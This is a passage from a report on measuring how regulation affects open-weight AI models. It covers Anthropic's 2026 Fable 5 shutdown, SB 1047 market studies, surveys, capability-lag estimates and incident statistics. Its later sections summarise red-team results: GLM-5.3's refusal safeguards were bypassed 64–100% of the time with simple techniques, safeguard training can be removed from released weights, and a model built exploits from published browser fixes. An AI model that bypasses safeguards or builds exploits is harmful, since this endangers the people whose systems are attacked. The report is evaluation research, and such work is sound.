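A researcher could track withdrawals by saving a list of models every day and investigating each one that disappears. Hugging Face shows a digital fingerprint for large files, so the researcher could identify exact copies even under a new name. Converting a model to another format changes the fingerprint, so the researcher would also need to search names and descriptions. The results should include who removed the model, why, how long a copy took to appear and whether that copy attracted as many downloads as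 the original. Recording who removed each model would avoid the main uncertainty in the Play Store study.

### Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 could be the best natural experiment on how users move between closed and open models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on the afternoon of Friday 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The models had launched three days earlier, as Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

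Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Its other models stayed available. Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

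No published measurements show whether users switched to open-weight models or later switched back. Public download counts can't show this because they don't identify users and because a company can start using weights months after downloading them. Anthropic's records would show which customers returned, but not what they had used in the meantime.

OpenRouter has more suitable data. The researcher would need each account's daily tokens by model, with names removed, from at least May to August. The researcher would then compare accounts that used Fable 5 before the shutdown with similar accounts that didn't. The figures in this invented example show the share of each group's tokens that open-weight models processed.

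| Accounts | 1–8 June | 9–12 June | 13–30 June | July, after access returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used Fable 5 at launch | 25% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Did not use it | 25% | 25% | 27% | 27% |

The shutdown seems to have increased the open-weight share by 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points if the baseline is the three days after launch, but by 2 − 2 = 0 if it is the week before launch. Both calculations are correct. Users had left open models for Fable 5, and after the shutdown they went back to using open models as much as before, but no more. In July they returned to Fable 5, so the gap between the groups was again five points. If they had stayed with open models, that would suggest that practice with a model makes people reluctant to leave it, as Xu and colleagues assume in their theory of openness mandates.

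Weekends and holidays also complicate the measurement. Fable 5 was available from Tuesday to Friday, and the shutdown began just before a weekend, when people do less office work. Access returned two days before the American Independence Day holiday. The researcher should compare the same weekdays and check for similar patterns in earlier weeks.

People who try a new model within three days are also unusually willing to switch, so their behaviour may not apply to ordinary customers. Many would probably have moved to another Anthropic model, since that required the least work. The shutdown may also have affected customers who had never used Fable 5. A European bank, for example, might have adopted an open-weight model because it had just seen the US government cut off a commercial service overnight. If such customers were in the comparison group, the estimate would miss this response, which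 could be the most lasting one. Comparing American and foreign customers would help detect it, but would not reveal a change that affected both groups equally.

Even a good estimate would cover only the loss of a closed model. It could help predict whether strict rules for closed models would push users towards open ones, but not what happens when a government restricts open weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, people would have had three days to download them before the order arrived, and those copies would have kept working. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

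Because of this difference, a study of an open-weight model's withdrawal also has to measure how much people still use the model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, its customers' use of the model fell to zero for about eighteen days, so any effect on them came from a complete loss of access. After the withdrawal of an open-weight model, use might fall by 90% or hardly at all. Without measuring use, a researcher who found no reduction in harm would not know whether the model had been harmless or people had continued to use it.

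## Market prices, surveys and experiments, with California's vetoed bill as the test case

For nearly eight months in 2024, SB 1047 might have become law. Investors could trade on that possibility and developers could change their plans early, while companies lobbied and legislators rewrote the text. The records from those months show what people expected the bill to do, or what they wanted legislators to think it would do. The bill can't show whether developers would have complied, because Governor Newsom vetoed it before anyone had to.

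### The bill's timeline

*[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) gives the dates and votes for most of the bill's history. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom, speaking at a conference in San Francisco on 17 September, worried about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

| Date in 2024 | Event | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Senator Scott Wiener introduces the bill | A strict law is possible |
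| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 | A law is more likely |
| 15 August | Wiener amends it substantially | The duties will be different |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16; the Senate then approves the amended text, 30–9 | Only the governor can stop it |
| 17 September | Newsom voices concern about open source | A veto is more likely |
| 29 September, a Sunday | Newsom vetoes it | There will be no law |

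The August amendments removed the threat of perjury charges and a planned regulatory body, the Frontier Model Division. But legislators also tightened the bill by bringing the first outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show. If share prices moved in mid-August, a researcher couldn't tell which change had moved them.

The veto isn't evidence that the bill would have harmed open models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, didn't mention open source. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it applied regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Supporters of the bill doubted that these were his real reasons. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters, pointed to lobbying by rich donors.

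### Testing for a reaction in share prices

A financial event study checks whether a company's shares moved unusually around a dated piece of news. The researcher first estimates the expected return, meaning the return the shares would normally have had given what the whole market did that day. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies companies that newly qualified under two index providers' rules, uses the standard formula:

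Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ + εᵢₜ

Rᵢₜ is company i's return on day t and Rₘₜ is the market's. The researcher estimates αᵢ, the company's usual return when the market doesn't move, and βᵢ, its sensitivity to the market, from trading days 250 to 30 before the event. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and expected returns:

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ)

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a chosen event window, often a few days. For example, if α = 0.05% and β = 1.2, the expected return is 0.65% on a day when the market rises 0.5%. If the shares rise 1% that day, the abnormal return is 0.35%.

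The best dates for an event study of SB 1047 are those of Newsom's two interventions in September. The Office of the Governor of California's *TODAY* (2024), a press notice, put the start of his conference appearance at 3 p.m., two hours after the New York market closed, so the first full trading day afterwards was Wednesday 18 September. Shares couldn't react to the veto until Monday 30 September. The estimation period would end on 6 August, before the amendments and final votes. If investors thought the bill would hurt a company, its shares should have had positive abnormal returns on both September trading days.

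The veto's effect would be hard to detect even in the share price of Meta, the best-known American publisher of open weights at the time. Meta earns almost all its money from advertising and was then worth about $1.4 trillion. Suppose investors thought the law would cost it $5 billion, or 0.36% of its value. Investors also had some idea of the outcome before the veto. At one point before the decision, the odds on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a play-money prediction market, were 77% for a veto and 23% for the bill becoming law. On those odds, the veto removed a 23% chance of losing 0.36%, so Meta's shares should have risen by about 0.08%. They often move by more than 1% in a day for reasons unrelated to the rest of the market.

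Averaging over many companies can reveal smaller effects. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) does this for bank fines, which happen on different dates, so unrelated news tends to cancel out. SB 1047 was vetoed only once, and any other news that Monday affected all the companies at once, so it would not cancel out in the same way. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) groups companies by how closely their shares follow the paper's own AI index and compares the groups around model releases. A researcher could reuse the groups for SB 1047, but they would mostly reflect exposure to AI in general, not to open weights.

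Many of the developers with the most at stake, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, weren't listed on any exchange in 2024. Traders have since found ways to bet on such companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a contract that tracks Anthropic's value. It fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion when the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, then rose again after a day or two. A study would have found a loss of about 14% using a one-day window, but might have found hardly any using a longer one.

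Leaks are another difficulty. In the comments on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, one trader believed that someone close to Newsom had given news of the veto to the Wall Street Journal first. A leak on the Sunday of the veto wouldn't matter for daily share prices, because the market was closed. But people who learned of Newsom's intentions earlier could have traded before the event window began. A longer window would include their trades, but also a lot of other news, such as the Federal Reserve's half-point interest rate cut on 18 September and Meta's release of Llama 3.2 a week later.

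A clear rise in Meta's shares after the veto would show only that investors expected higher profits without the law. They might equally have welcomed a law that stopped Meta from giving away expensive models. No published study seems to have tried this calculation for SB 1047, and the result would be weak evidence about the bill's effect on open releases.

### What bettors expected

Traders in prediction markets bet on the law itself, so Meta's advertising business doesn't distort the prices. According to Struct, a site that tracks such markets, 519 traders exchanged about $554,000 on whether SB 1047 would become law. Prices from the evening of 17 September would show how much Newsom's remarks changed the odds. The researcher could then divide a company's abnormal return by that change. If the odds of a law fell from 40% to 25% and the abnormal return was 0.3%, the implied cost of the law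 would be 0.3%/0.15, or 2% of the company's value.

Measuring a rule's effects from market prices requires the full price history. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a forecasting question with 118 participants, displays a final probability of 1%, but it stayed open until the day after the veto, so that figure reflects news of the veto.

One market, Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?*, combined that question with whether Meta would release Llama 4 as open source, which comes close to addressing the bill's effect on open weights.

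| | Llama 4 open | Llama 4 not open | Chance of an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 4% | 4% | 4/8 = 50% |
| SB 1047 doesn't become law | 71% | 21% | 71/92 = 77% |

Bettors therefore thought an open release was 27 percentage points less likely if the bill became law. But only 16 people had traded, and rounding alone means the 50% could be anywhere from about 44% to 56%. The law also may not explain the gap. An alarming AI incident, for example, could have made Newsom more likely to sign and Meta less likely to publish.

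Manifold later showed the chance of the law at about 1%, and the gap had grown to 44 points. By then nobody could earn much by correcting the odds for a law that wasn't going to happen. The question's wording was also a problem, because it required an open-source licence such as MIT or Apache. Meta published Llama 4's weights under its own licence, so a strict reading would count the release as not open.

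Most forecasts that assumed the bill would pass can never be scored. For example, bettors on Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models* gave a 55% chance that the law would cover models from more than ten organisations in 2029, but the rules cancelled all bets if the bill was vetoed. On another Manifold question, which can still be settled, bettors gave a 61% chance that, without the law, someone would release an open model by 1 January 2027 that was large enough for SB 1047 to have covered it. If nobody does by then, the bill would have had no open releases to prevent in that period, unless developers had planned models that large and dropped them for other reasons.

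Manifold's *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models* proposed a bunching test in advance. It would have counted a four-to-one ratio of open-weight models just below the cut-off to those above it as evidence of an effective ban. Large models are rare even without a law, so that ratio could have arisen without any developer avoiding the cut-off.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

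Financial markets seem to react differently to open and closed models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied US bond yields around 47 major language-model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. The regression estimates a separate average effect for each day from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, and accounts for overlap between release windows.

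Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference was 27 to 30 basis points, with a p-value below 0.01. Randomly reassigning the release dates to the two groups rarely produced a gap as large. Björkegren found no similar gap between models of different performance or, among open models, between those from Chinese and other developers. The evidence for the rise around open releases is weaker than the evidence for the overall difference, and in some tests the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

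The estimates are also suspiciously large. The regression adds up the effects of successive releases, so the estimates, taken literally, imply that closed releases lowered 30-year yields by more than three percentage points in total and open ones raised them by about three. Long-term yields averaged about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024. Some of the movement probably came from other news. Björkegren acknowledges that this could happen if open and closed release dates differ systematically.

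The events behind these results are releases that no rule caused or prevented, so the results don't measure the effects of regulation. To apply the figures to a rule, a researcher would need to know how many open releases it stopped and assume that cancelling a release has the opposite effect to making one. It is also unclear whether higher yields are good news. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect open models to bring more borrowing for investment, faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. The results for technology shares might have helped to choose between these explanations, but they were too imprecise.

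### Predictions of harm to open models

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted serious damage. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2024) warned that developers would be liable for what others did with their models. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's view that the bill would "shackle open-source development", because few people would build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. Mozilla, quoted by Roll Call, thought the bill would probably have excluded companies, academics and nonprofits that build on open source. *Open Letter*, addressed to Newsom, contains a similar prediction.

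Many of these people had money at stake. Li was reportedly developing an AI start-up, which Astral Codex Ten says Andreessen Horowitz had backed. The consultancy Encina Advisors made the most dramatic forecast, concluding that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised the forecast for the business group leading the opposition. Bettors on Manifold, who had no such stake, gave a 12% chance that two or more AI organisations would shift significant operations out of California and blame the law.

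People who work with open models know things about them that bettors don't, and their forecasts can be right even if they have a financial interest. But opponents of a bill have a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm it would do, and if they stop it, nobody can check their predictions. Supporters have an incentive to play down the harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener argued that amendments had dealt with the open-source community's concerns.

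Each statement also has to be compared with the bill's text at the time. Midha wrote in June, two months before the main amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Artificial Intelligence* that the bill was "a moving target".

Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than letters to legislators. A researcher could look for training runs cancelled, teams relocated or licences redrafted while the bill was pending. They could also compare listed companies' reports to investors with their lobbying letters, because misleading shareholders can bring legal penalties. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta told legislators the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". If Meta never mentioned the bill to shareholders as a material risk, that would be a reason to discount the claim.

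Meta published its largest Llama model in July 2024, while the bill was still pending. But the model was too small for the bill to cover, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out at the time, so its release doesn't test the chilling effect.

Developers' conduct under SB 53 is only a partial test of how SB 1047 would have affected open releases. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to prepare a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). California companies, including NVIDIA, have kept publishing weights since the resulting law took effect, which counts against the idea that any state law on frontier models would end open releases. It doesn't show that SB 1047 would have been harmless, because SB 53 lacks the provisions that critics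 feared and most open models are too small for either law to cover.

Some developers became more cautious even though SB 1047 was vetoed. In July 2025, before SB 53 became law, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its critics could easily have cited that statement as proof that they were right.

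### What surveys have asked

The fight over SB 1047 also showed how much the wording of a survey matters. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents of the bill published a poll with a heavily slanted question. When the two sides agreed on a neutral wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. These polls measured public support, which is a poor guide to what developers would do.

No published survey appears to ask developers of open-weight models how a particular release rule would change their next release. The nearest studies cover other people or other laws:

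| Study | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| *From Obligation to Specification* | 15 respondents, 58 questions | 47% spend under ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and GDPR |
| *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* | Open-source developers, plus 31,462 proposed code changes | Mostly negative views of GDPR, and more work on changes related to it |
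| Linux Foundation | Organisations and developers using open source | 62% know little about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* | 14 open language-model projects | Developers have social, economic and technological motives |

The 47% in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) represents seven of 15 respondents. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 73%. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) uses far more data, comparing 15,731 code changes related to GDPR with as many unrelated ones. It shows that privacy work took more coding and reviewing, but it doesn't show that anyone abandoned a project.

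The Linux Foundation (2025) result and Techzine's *‘Regulations are no fun, but uncertainty is even less so’* both indicate that many open-source developers don't know what European law requires of them. Their answers about how they would respond may reflect what they have heard about the law rather than its actual requirements. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) includes no questions about regulation, but some of the projects it covers wanted to promote open science or support neglected languages. Developers with those aims might accept compliance costs that would deter a company.

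Low response rates also make survey results uncertain. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 developers, 100 reply, and 60 of those say they would stop publishing under a new rule. The share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the other 900. Developers who feel most threatened are probably the most likely to answer. Asking about past behaviour helps reduce exaggeration but doesn't solve the problem of missing answers. Janßen and colleagues, for example, asked German app developers whether they had already removed an app because of GDPR.

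### An experiment with hypothetical rules

A researcher could show each developer several hypothetical laws with randomly varied terms. One law might cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, require an annual audit and make the developer liable for modified copies. Another might start at 10^26 FLOP and require only a training-data summary. For each law, the developer would estimate the chance that it would publish its next model's weights within a year, and say which licence it would use.

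Because the terms vary independently, the effect of liability is the average answer with the liability clause minus the average without it. Suppose 200 developers each assess six laws, half of which contain the clause. If their stated chance of publishing averages 48% with the clause and 60% without it, liability reduces stated willingness to publish by 12 percentage points. If the answers are independent and have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.4 points.

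A law like SB 1047, however, would have covered only a handful of developers. With ten developers, the margin grows to about 15 points, and including a dozen employees of the same company wouldn't reduce it, because they don't count as separate developers. The experiment would be much better suited to rules that cover many small developers.

The survey would also measure stated intentions, which developers might exaggerate to influence policy. The researcher could test for this by randomly telling half the developers that lawmakers will see a summary of their group's answers, and telling the other half that only academics will see its answers. Both statements would have to be true. If the first group predicts far more cancelled releases, the difference is an estimate of the exaggeration.

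*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this kind of design to measure what kind of regulation members of the public prefer. Respondents choose between pairs of proposals that differ in their purpose, in who writes the rules and in whether they are national or international. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with open-weight developers.

### An experiment with compliance reminders

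The other experiment would measure what developers do. A platform such as Hugging Face would identify developers who appear to be missing a required document, send reminders to a random half and, two months later, compare the share of each group that had fixed the problem. The difference would measure the effect of a reminder under an existing law, not the effect of the law itself. A large difference would suggest that many developers had overlooked the requirement, and a small one that they were unwilling or unable to meet it.

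The closest precedent is an experiment on German websites. A German court had ruled that using Google Analytics without a setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses breached privacy law. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 4,594 owners of sites that did this to receive either no message or one of several versions of a warning. Over the study, 56.6% of the notified owners fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

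The wording and the sender made a big difference. Emails from computer scientists about privacy led 33.9% of owners to act, while letters citing the law from a university law group led 76.3% to act. By mistake, all the law group's reminder letters mentioned fines, so its results can't cleanly separate the effect of mentioning fines from that of mentioning the law. In a follow-up survey of 477 owners, at least a tenth of those contacted, 19.5% said they hadn't known their site used Google Analytics.

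AI developers would probably respond less to a reminder about training-data summaries, which take far more work than changing a setting. There are also too few developers for a reliable experiment. Detecting a rise in compliance from 10% to 25% would take about 100 developers in each group, and the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries in early December had only 46 models. Reminders about missing licence texts would make a better first experiment, because the software Jewitt and colleagues used found thousands of cases and owners can fix each one in minutes.

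The platform should randomise by developer, because a developer reminded about one model may correct all their models. It should also record deletions and new access restrictions, since a frightening message could lead developers to withdraw a model. It shouldn't count new mentions of the AI Act as a success, since a reminder could easily produce more of the bare compliance statements that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found.

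*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on Hugging Face in which the researchers wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. This measures how users respond to better documentation, not how developers respond to a legal duty. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so documenting a model can be quick. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of legal reminders to model developers.

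California may soon give platforms a reason to send these reminders. According to the technology blog The Build, a state rule due to take effect on 1 January 2027 forbids platforms that host model weights from knowingly offering generative AI systems that lack required disclosures. This makes it awkward to have a control group that gets no reminder, because once a platform has identified a system without the disclosures, it can't leave the developer alone for two months and keep offering the download. It could still remind every developer at once and randomise the wording, which would show whether citing the law or offering technical help works better.

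## Whether a rule changed risks and benefits

If a reminder experiment led developers to add the documents they had left out, that would not show whether the new documents protected anyone. A training-data summary may help a novelist find out whether a company trained on her books, but it does nothing to stop a fraudster from using the model.

A fall in releases is no better evidence of safety. Security teams and researchers would lose access to any model that a rule kept from being released, which could leave people less protected.

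### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. The paper proposes that researchers assess it in six steps, describing the threat and the likely attackers, the risk that already exists, the defences already in place, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily defenders could respond, and the remaining uncertainty. It applies these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and finds six of the analyses incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

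Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop, and victims had already come forward. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

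The judgement on software flaws is now out of date. It assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and it came more than two years before open-weight models could build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) on their own. Anyone who relies on marginal risk has to measure it again for each generation of models, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with closed models and existing tools.

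### From a rule to less harm

To reduce harm by limiting releases, a rule has to change several things in turn.

| Link | What to measure | Why the link may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to release | The most capable model anyone can download, compared with an estimate for a world without the rule | A developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent |
| Release to misuse | How many people attempt an attack, which models they use and how often they succeed | They use an older open model or a closed one |
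| Misuse to harm | Money lost, people hurt or services interrupted per successful attack | Defenders stop the attack or limit the damage |

In a hypothetical example, criminals use a new open-weight model for 1,000 fraud attempts a year. They succeed 5% of the time and take $10,000 from each victim, so victims lose $500,000. If a rule had stopped the release, 100 of those attempts wouldn't have happened. In the other 900, the criminals would have used an older model and succeeded 4% of the time, so victims would have lost $360,000. The rule would have prevented all misuse of the new model but reduced victims' losses by only 28%.

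Documentation duties aim at different harms, so their effects have to be traced through different steps. For the training-data summary, a researcher could count how many copyright holders used one to find their work, and how many then got it removed or were paid for it. A study that looked for an effect on hacking would find none, but that result wouldn't show whether the duty works.

### Indicators, thresholds and responses

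*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), drew on 332 public comments. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. NTIA advised monitoring open weights without restricting them and proposed a way to track the risks.

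The scheme itself is in NTIA's *Recommendations*, a chapter of the same report. The government would collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it. For each risk, it would keep:

- one or more leading indicators, which are technical or social signs that a risk is approaching;
- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of possible responses for when an indicator reaches its threshold.

For cyberattacks, an indicator might be how far the best closed model gets through a simulated company network without help. The threshold might be a complete attack, and the response might be compulsory testing of open models before release. NTIA's possible responses range from a full ban on distributing a model, to limiting access to hosted versions or approved researchers, to measures that don't restrict the weights, such as better email filters or controls on dangerous materials. NTIA wanted the government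 to consider benefits too, and to restrict weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

The scheme would help a later evaluation because officials would have to say in advance what they were worried about and how they would measure it. But the scheme wouldn't show whether their response worked, because an indicator that fell after the government acted might have fallen anyway. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

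### How long before open models catch up

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it. During that time, officials can study the capability in closed models, before it is released in open-weight models and can no longer be withdrawn.

Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how long open models lag behind closed ones. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes one estimate of about a year and a half and another of six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said that an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but that Llama 2 had taken only eight months to rival GPT-3.5.

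Recent estimates of the lag are mostly shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's own figures by date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and related skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested similar skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index of capability.

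| Source and date | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
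| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |

The choice of test explains some of the differences. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks but nearly seven months behind in simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The gap can be larger on the most serious outcomes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British test in July in which Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

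*How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models trail the frontier by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, which probably makes some open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The measurement dates matter just as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, Raschka's figure had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. If a rule had taken effect in mid-November, comparing the two figures would show the delay growing by almost half, even though no developer had changed anything.

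The same model looks much further behind in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, so the delay on AISI's simulated networks was about five months. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government that can test models before their release therefore has more time to prepare.

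### Why a longer delay doesn't prove that a rule worked

AISI's estimate of the delay before open models catch up in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, towards the end of the earlier period. This timing alone would not show that the Act caused the change, whether the delay had shrunk or grown.

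Closed developers can change the delay too. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after four months. After a new rule, the next closed model comes out in July and an open one matches it in January, six months later. The rule may have held the open model back from November, or the closed developer may have moved its release forward from September. Either would add two months to the delay.

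Open developers may also delay releasing weights for their own reasons. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. If a law on such models had come into force that month, a researcher could easily have attributed the two-week delay to the law.

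A study could compare the delay across skills. If a rule targeted hacking ability, and the delay grew by three months in cybersecurity but by one month in mathematics, the estimated effect would be two months. This could work if developers responded by training their models less on hacking, but it would fail if they withheld whole models, because the same weights contain both skills and both delays would grow together.

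### Controlled studies of misuse

The best way to measure how much a model helps an attacker is to give people a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and randomly assign the tools they can use. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies on biological attacks that found language models didn't significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet. We can infer little from those results about the far stronger models of late 2026. Information may also not have been the main obstacle to such attacks.

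A study evaluating a rule on open weights would need more than two groups. Suppose 20% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 30% with an older open-weight model, 32% with a closed model and 40% with a new open-weight model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but a rule that stopped its release would lower the success rate by only eight points, because attackers could turn to the closed model. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 400 people in each group.

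Tests without human participants are cheaper. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studies the period between Mozilla publishing a security fix for its Firefox browser and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 in computing per version. This is strong evidence of what the model can do, but to estimate marginal risk, a researcher would also need to know what the same attack costs with an older model or a skilled person.

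### Tests of safeguards

Several groups have tested whether open-weight models refuse dangerous requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on protected Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but other groups found similar results. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open-weight models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its risky cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

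A developer could comply with a rule requiring safeguards by training its model to refuse more requests, which would raise the refusal rate on the day of release. But people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. An evaluation should therefore test the model again after a determined user has tried to remove its safeguards, and count only the improvement that remains as an effect of the rule. It also shouldn't assume that closed models are safe, since their safeguards sometimes fail.

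### Incident records

Incident records are closer to actual harm, but they are harder to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from early autumn that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by his argument, though he was nervous about it.

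A month with few reported attacks is weak evidence, because attacks take time to prepare and victims take time to notice them. A wave of disclosures is also weak evidence, because a disclosure means that somebody, often a defender, found a flaw. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations using Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Lambert points out that an attacker who has found a flaw must still complete several steps before anyone gets hurt.

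Records of misuse probably also undercount attacks that used open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model can search its logs and report what it finds, but nobody keeps such logs for a model on a criminal's own computer. Suppose closed and open models were each used in 50 attacks. If investigators identified the model in 60% of the closed-model attacks but only 10% of the open-model attacks, the record would show 30 attacks with closed models and five with open ones. A useful record would include which model the attackers used, how investigators know, and whether an older model could have done the same job.

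### The problem of rare events

The harms that worry lawmakers most are rare, so it takes a very long time to tell whether a rule has reduced them. Suppose serious incidents involving open-weight models happen twice a year on average, and a rule cuts that to once a year. If one incident occurs in the first year, that is only weak evidence that the rule worked, because there would be a 41% chance of seeing one incident or none even if the average were still two.

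A common standard is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. This means at most a 5% chance of declaring success if the rule did nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If incidents are independent (a Poisson distribution), the calculation goes like this:

1. After 9.1 years at the old rate, we would expect about 18.2 incidents.
2. At that rate, the chance of 11 or fewer is 5%, so 11 or fewer counts as evidence of a fall.
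3. If the rule halved the rate, we would expect 9.1 incidents, and the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 79%.

It would take about nine years to detect that a rule had halved the number of serious incidents, assuming researchers knew the old rate exactly. If they had to estimate the old rate, they would need about 18 years of data from before the rule and another 18 from after it. No rate would stay constant for that long while models improve every few months.

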